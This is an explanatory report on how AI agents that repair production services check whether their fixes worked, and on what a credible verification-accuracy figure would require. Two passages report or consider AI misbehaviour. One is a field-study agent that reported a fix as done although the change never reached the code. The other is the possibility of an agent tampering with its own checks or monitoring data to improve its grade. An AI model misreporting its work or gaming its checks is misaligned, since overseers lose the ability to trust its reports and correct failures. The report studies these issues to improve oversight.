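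The two methods can also work together. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares three ways of scoring agents during training. The agents did best when a language model judged each run with the help of a program's list of database changes. The program alone sometimes rejected good runs because of flaws in the simulated environment.

For most repairs, the important conditions are easy to read, such as a port number, an error rate or the result of a test payment. A program should decide whether these are met. A model judge can then examine conditions that no program covers and cases where the program's result looks odd.

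### What independence requires

Using a second model does not by itself make a check independent. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for desktop tasks that saw only the task and the machine, not the agent's account of its work, and could not use the file editor. In one case it detected that an agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events, but it accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Only 29 of the 108 tasks ended in a perfect result, so at most 29 of the 97 results it accepted were perfect.

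Yang and colleagues explain that the checker found missing or misplaced output but often could not work out the correct values independently. Both the agent and the checker ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may also have made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can matter more than the checker's general accuracy. If 20 of 100 repairs fail and a checker misses 10% of failures at random, it accepts about two bad repairs. If half of those failures come from a wrong diagnosis that the checker shares, it accepts all ten of them and about one of the other ten, or about 11 in total.

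An independent check needs its own evidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate software through its screens, in which the agent can never certify its own work. A separate verifier takes new screenshots and looks for signs that the agent made the intended change, so a condition that was already true doesn't count as success. It also checks that protected fields have not changed. For the payment service, the checker should send its own test payment after the repair instead of reading the output of the agent's test.

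The checker should also have its own read-only credentials, and the agent should not be able to change the check or the monitoring data it uses. Otherwise, an agent that accidentally stops the metrics program can make a failed repair look successful. The same separation helps if an agent tries to influence its own grade.

Finally, someone has to set the success criteria before the repair starts. In *Veritas* (2026), a program writes the check using only the task and the starting state, with no access to any agent's actions. For tau2-bench, that check later receives the agent's messages and the database from before and after the run. A team could require, before the agent starts, that 99% of payments succeed for ten minutes. If the agent then concludes that low memory caused the failure, it can add a condition about memory, but it can't drop the one about payments.

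## Agents in production: what would establish a claimed verification accuracy?

Companies that run agents on real services mostly publish incident counts and hours saved. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each described how their agents check a repair, but not how often the check is wrong.

### Google's AI Operator and Actus

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes two Google systems that work together. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running.) AI Operator investigates an alert and chooses a repair. It can go ahead alone for minor incidents, but a person must approve critical operations. AI Operator sends each request to Actus, a control system that does a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident and checks for conflicting actions before making the change.

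After the repair, Actus polls the infrastructure to check whether the action succeeded. AI Operator waits for a "predefined period" and stops if the alert has cleared. If the incident is still going on, it investigates again. This second check is ITBench's rule with a wait added, so its accuracy depends heavily on the length of the wait, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give. They report that AI Operator has run on "thousands of incidents", but not how many it repaired or how often an alert cleared while the fault remained.

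Every night, Google tests whether the agent chooses the right repair by running it on recent incidents and comparing its proposed repairs with "Golden data" that people have verified. A proposal to roll back counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version. Google summarises the results as precision (the share of proposed repairs that match the golden data) and recall (the share of repairs in the golden data that the agent proposed).

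As in R2Act, these scores measure agreement with repairs that people accepted, not the accuracy of a check. The labels may also be wrong. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's system suggests which actions ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is plausible but wrong. The label also records what the engineer believed at that moment, before any relapse.

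Google could probably measure more than this. In an A/B test, AI-written hypotheses about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigation by 10%. A company with enough incidents to run that test also has enough to check a random sample of repairs a week later.

### Azure SRE Agent and a restart at 3:47 a.m.

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent describes a fixed sequence of steps that ends with "verify the fix worked". In its example, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a service called prod-api, which has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%. The agent retrieves a record of a similar incident on January 15 that a restart resolved. It restarts the service, measures memory use at 42% and marks the incident resolved.

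The lower reading doesn't rule out a memory leak. In the example, the cause may still be there, since a similar problem had come back after the earlier restart.

Suppose memory was also at 42% at 1:30, and the leak resumes at the same rate. Memory then rises 52 percentage points in 137 minutes, and the alert returns at about 6 a.m. Half an hour after the restart, memory would be at about 53%, far below the alert level but clearly rising. Checking the trend could catch this relapse long before checking the level would.

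Microsoft also reports that it runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, with over 35,000 incidents mitigated and more than 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. A count of successes does not give an error rate. If 1% of those incidents had not really been mitigated, the count would include about 350 failures. Weak repairs can even raise the count, because an agent that restarts a leaking service every night adds about 30 mitigations a month, while one that fixes the leak adds only one.

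Microsoft's *Incident platforms* lists the incidents an agent reviewed and those it mitigated, so a customer can calculate the share mitigated. Microsoft's *Track incident value* describes a dashboard with a success rate and a quality score. Each time the agent processes an incident, it records whether it mitigated the incident, assisted a person or escalated. If the success rate comes from these records, it measures how often the agent recorded a success. If the problem returned the next day, it would probably appear as a new incident and leave the old record unchanged.

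The default settings make errors in the check more important. Microsoft's quickstart plan handles the highest-priority alerts in fully autonomous mode, whereas Google limits autonomous repairs to minor incidents. However, a new Azure agent can only read data until the customer grants it permission to make changes.

### Anthropic's on-call agent

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds to failures in the company's system for building and testing code. In one incident, about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag (a setting that turns a piece of code on or off), and an engineer asked a colleague to switch it back. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and that the error rate was back to baseline. Neither result directly shows that the 44 tests ran again, which would have been the natural way to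 check the outcome.

Claude verifies repairs with many of the same tools it used to investigate, so whatever misled it during the diagnosis can mislead it again during the check. *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, by Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives an example from the servers that run Claude. These servers keep a cache of intermediate results, and when they lose it, they have to process many prompts again. The graphs then show requests and errors rising together. Claude concluded each time that demand had increased and that the team should add servers, although Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. Adding servers might well reduce the errors, and a check on errors and capacity would then pass while the cache was still broken.

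Palcuie also answers the broader question of whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents by itself. The answer is no.

### Eight database incidents

Unlike these company accounts, *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, November 2026), a small field study, records what happened after each first fix. It follows Claude Code through eight incidents in ten days in a production system that sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weights DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus.

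| Incident | Did the first attempt hold? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memory exhaustion | Partly | More memory stopped the crashes, but the program still loaded a whole audience at once |
| Summary lock | No | The errors continued, with 12 in six minutes |
| Pair lock | No | The agent first wanted to check whether unlocking had worked, but the real fix was to keep a transaction open |
| Early commit | Yes | |
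| Missing monitor card | Yes | |
| Low throughput | No | Measurements refuted six explanations in turn |
| Race between two processes | No | The agent pursued an older, unrelated problem |
| Deadlock retry | No | The agent's fix for deadlocks discarded work that had not yet been saved |

Of the first attempts at eight incidents, two held, one held partly and five did not. With so few incidents, two full successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. All five failures depended on several processes running at once, which the agent could not reproduce on a single machine.

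Pinto counted an attempt as failed if the agent later reported that it had failed or if a later code change corrected it. Outcomes were therefore judged on later evidence, but without a fixed follow-up period. Seven of the eight incidents eventually got a fix that held. By Pinto's account, the team caught the incorrect fixes only because a person knew enough to demand the right evidence and verify the result.

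The agent often could not have done this itself. It had no live view of database locks, and its logs cut off the deadlock report before the part that identified the processes involved. In one incident, it had to release new code to production just to see which locks were active. An agent with such limited access can't run a good check even if it can identify one.

Three days before the study window, the agent also reported a fix as done although the change had never reached the code. It discovered this itself in a later turn. This is a false success in production, but a single case can't show how often they occur. Pinto was both the engineer directing the agent and the only person who classified the incidents.

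### AOI's 94.2%

Research papers can also report figures that look like verification accuracy but measure something else. *AOI* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one agent that plans, one that only reads data and one that makes changes. The paper reports that the system succeeded in 94.2% of 1,000 fault-injection scenarios on AIOpsLab, took 22.1 minutes on average and had a 3.1% rate of "false-positive actions".

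The 94.2% is the share of incidents the system resolved. To measure the accuracy of its checks, we would need to know whether AOI marked the other 58 or so scenarios as resolved. The checks could have caught all of these failed repairs or none of them. Even if they caught none, "resolved" would still have been the correct verdict 94.2% of the time.

The 3.1% figure doesn't establish AOI's verification accuracy, because Bai and colleagues don't define a false-positive action or say whether the percentage refers to actions, scenarios or healthy systems. An unnecessary restart is also a different error from accepting a restart that failed. When they tested AOI without its "safety verifier", success fell to 92.0%, but that component judges an action before it happens. AOI also checks health metrics after each action, and they report no comparable test of that step.

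AOI also scored 92.1 to 93.4% on three collections of recorded production logs, with average resolution times of 21.7 to 22.9 minutes. As in ITBench-AA, an agent working from recordings has no live system to repair. Bai and colleagues define success only as whether the incident "is resolved" and don't explain how they applied this to recordings. They also don't describe an observation window. The 94.2% is therefore weak evidence about how often AOI's repairs would last, and almost no evidence about how well AOI recognises repairs that don't last.

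### What an accuracy figure needs

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Let w be the share of repairs that work, r the share of working repairs that the check rejects, and a the share of failed repairs that it accepts. Correct verdicts are working repairs that pass and failed repairs that don't, so

accuracy = w · (1 − r) + (1 − w) · (1 − a)

A check that always reports "worked" has r = 0 and a = 1. If 90% of repairs work, its accuracy is 90%. The table compares it with two made-up checks that examine the system.

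| Check | False rejections (r) | False acceptances (a) | Accuracy if 90% of repairs work | Accuracy if 50% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "worked" | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Moderate | 5% | 20% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Strict | 12% | 0% | 89.2% | 94% |

The strict check catches every failure, but when 90% of repairs work, it is less accurate than no check. When half of them work, it is the most accurate of the three. As with alarms after repairs in SREGym, the result depends on how often repairs fail. An operator therefore needs both error rates, r and a, and the share of repairs that work. The formula then gives the accuracy at a different success rate, as long as the error rates stay the same.

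Error rates measured in a test may not hold in production, because they depend on the mix of faults. Suppose a check accepts 5% of failed repairs when the fault is a wrong setting and 60% when it is a memory leak. If leaks account for a tenth of the failed repairs in a test, the overall false acceptance rate is 10.5%. If they account for half in production, the same check has a rate of 32.5%. Eight of ITBench's faults disappeared on restart, and a test with such faults would make both the agent and its check look better than they are.

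The figure also needs a definition of "worked" that includes a follow-up period. Microsoft's restart would count as a success after 30 minutes but, if the leak continued, as a failure after three hours. A longer period includes more relapses but also more unrelated failures. If a service has an unrelated failure every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one within 30 days of a repair is 39%. The definition therefore has to specify which later failures count, for example the same symptom in the same component within seven days.

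Someone also has to establish, independently of the check, whether each repair worked, including the repairs the check rejected. Rejected repairs are harder to judge because the agent may undo them before anyone can see whether they would have worked. Where the risk of harm is low, a team could leave a random sample of rejected repairs in place for a while and see whether the service recovers. Otherwise, it can replay them on a test system.

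### How many failed repairs are enough

The false acceptance rate can only be measured on repairs that failed, and a good agent produces few of them. In Incident-Arena's test with a returning fault, the oracle rejected all 11 false reports. If the true false acceptance rate is a, the chance of n correct rejections in a row is (1 − a)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

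a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 11 reports, this gives the 24% mentioned earlier.

| Failed repairs, all correctly rejected | False acceptance rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To show that a check accepts fewer than 1% of failed repairs, a team needs to test it on about 300 failed repairs and see it accept none. If it accepts one, the team needs about 470 in total. Collecting 300 failed repairs takes about 3,000 repairs if 10% of them fail, and about 15,000 if 2% fail.

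The failures must also be reasonably independent. If one bad release caused 250 of the 300, and the agent tried the same useless restart each time, the check was tested on nearly the same case 250 times.

A quicker method is to apply deliberately wrong or incomplete repairs to a test system and count how many the check accepts. A team can realistically collect 300 cases this way, and it knows the true outcome of each. The weakness is again the mix of faults, since people tend to plant the failures they have already thought of.

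### Failures that nobody reopens

In production, the easiest sign of a bad repair to observe is a reopened incident. Suppose an agent accepts 950 of its repairs, 100 of which have failed, but people reopen the incidents for only 40 of those 100. Counting only reopened incidents as failures makes the agent's acceptances look 95.8% accurate (910 of 950), when 89.5% (850 of 950) were correct.

The other 60 can go uncounted for several reasons. An engineer may open a new incident instead of reopening the old one, another automatic restart may hide the relapse, or customers may give up without reporting anything.

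Both percentages cover only accepted repairs. Suppose the agent also rejected 50 repairs, 40 of which had really failed:

| | Worked | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 850 | 100 | 950 |
| Rejected | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The check's accuracy over all 1,000 repairs is 89%, only three points better than accepting every repair. It accepted 100 of the 140 failed repairs, a false acceptance rate of 71%. If the team counted only reopened incidents, it would find 80 failures, 40 of them accepted, and calculate a false acceptance rate of 50%. A check can therefore have an apparent accuracy of 95.8% and still miss most failures.

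Auditing a random sample would reveal much of the problem. Suppose the team investigates 100 of the 910 accepted repairs that nobody reopened and finds that seven had failed, about as many as expected. At 95% confidence, between 2.9 and 13.9% of the 910 had failed, so the share of all accepted repairs that worked is between 82 and 93%. That range is wide, but it rules out 95.8%. The sample has to be random because engineers who choose which incidents to review will probably pick the suspicious ones and overestimate the failures.

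### Why anomaly-detection scores can't stand in

There is far more published data on anomaly detectors than on checks of repairs, so it is tempting to use a detector's benchmark score as its accuracy after a repair. The usual score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged time points that are really anomalous) and recall R (the share of anomalous time points that the detector flags):

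F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Many papers calculate it after point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any of them. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the original reason was that one alert is enough for an operator to look at the data and find the rest of the anomaly.

Point adjustment can give even random flags a high score. Suppose a record of 10,000 minutes contains one failure lasting 500 minutes, and a detector flags 1% of the minutes at random. It will flag about 5 minutes during the failure and 95 outside it, so precision is 5%, recall is 1% and F1 is 0.017. After point adjustment, all 500 minutes of the failure count as detected. Precision rises to 84% (500 of 595), recall to 100% and F1 to 0.91.

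This also happens on real benchmarks. In 2022, Kim and colleagues compared random scores with published detectors. The random scores got the highest adjusted F1 on most datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024).

The random detector is useless for checking a repair. Suppose an agent accepts a repair if the detector flags nothing for ten minutes. The chance of no flag is 0.99^10, or about 90%, whether or not the repair has worked, so the agent would accept about 90% of failed repairs even though the detector has an adjusted F1 of 0.91. Point adjustment gives a detector credit for flagging a long failure once, but a check has to flag the failure within the observation window.

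Later work tried to fix the score. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which makes the adjustment only if the detector flags at least K% of the stretch. Other researchers require a flag within the first few time steps, which is closer to what a check needs. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports the old score because a single industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings, but it acknowledges that this score can overestimate performance and also reports a PA%K score.

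The newer scores have their own weakness, because an unskilled detector can do well on some of them if only its best attempt counts. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the scores with random and other deliberately unskilled detectors on 250 data series. With one attempt per series, such a detector rarely reached 90% of the best real detector's score. The highest rate was 11% of the series, for affiliation-F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, the rate was 98% for affiliation-F1 and 60 to 64% for scores in the AUROC family, but only 6 to 14% for PA%K and most scores built on precision and recall.

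When a series has only one anomaly, a random detector's AUROC varies widely around 0.5, so some attempts score high by luck. Precision is harder to raise by luck when only about 0.3% of the points are anomalous. A team that tries many thresholds for its repair check and publishes the best result has the same problem as AUROC. It should settle on the check first and then test it on new repairs.

But even a fairly calculated F1 score would not measure verification accuracy, because the benchmarks label unusual stretches of data, not the outcomes of repairs. They also don't represent the restarts and backlogs that follow a repair. To learn how well a detector checks repairs, a team has to run it on data from the minutes after repairs with known outcomes.

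### Recording recovery separately

Operators can collect most of the necessary data as they work if they don't merge everything into one "success" field. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, its authorised execution and the verified recovery. They work mainly at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. They have not measured how well this record-keeping works.

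For the shop's payment Service, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The Service forwards to port 9367, but the pods listen on 9376 |
| Proposed change | Set `targetPort` to 9376 |
| Authorised execution | An engineer approved the change at 14:02, and the command returned no error at 14:03 |
| Verified recovery | From 14:04 to 14:14, 99.6% of payments succeeded, against a required 99% |

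Du and colleagues require an explicit acceptance criterion for the last entry. They also distinguish a check that found nothing wrong from one that could not collect its data. For example, if the metrics store had been down at 14:04, the recovery entry would show a failed observation.

Separate entries also show which step failed, which a single "success" or "failure" would not. In Pinto's summary-lock incident, the first fix reached production but the errors continued, so execution succeeded and recovery failed. In the memory incident, the crashes stopped and the diagnosis was right, but the proposed change addressed only the symptom.

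Microsoft's audit trail records the trigger, the action, the time and a result with "post-action verification", and Google stores every run of AI Operator. To calculate verification accuracy, a team would also need to record the outcome after a fixed follow-up period, as determined by someone other than the agent, for at least a random sample of repairs. Both companies could add this record without changing how their agents make repairs.
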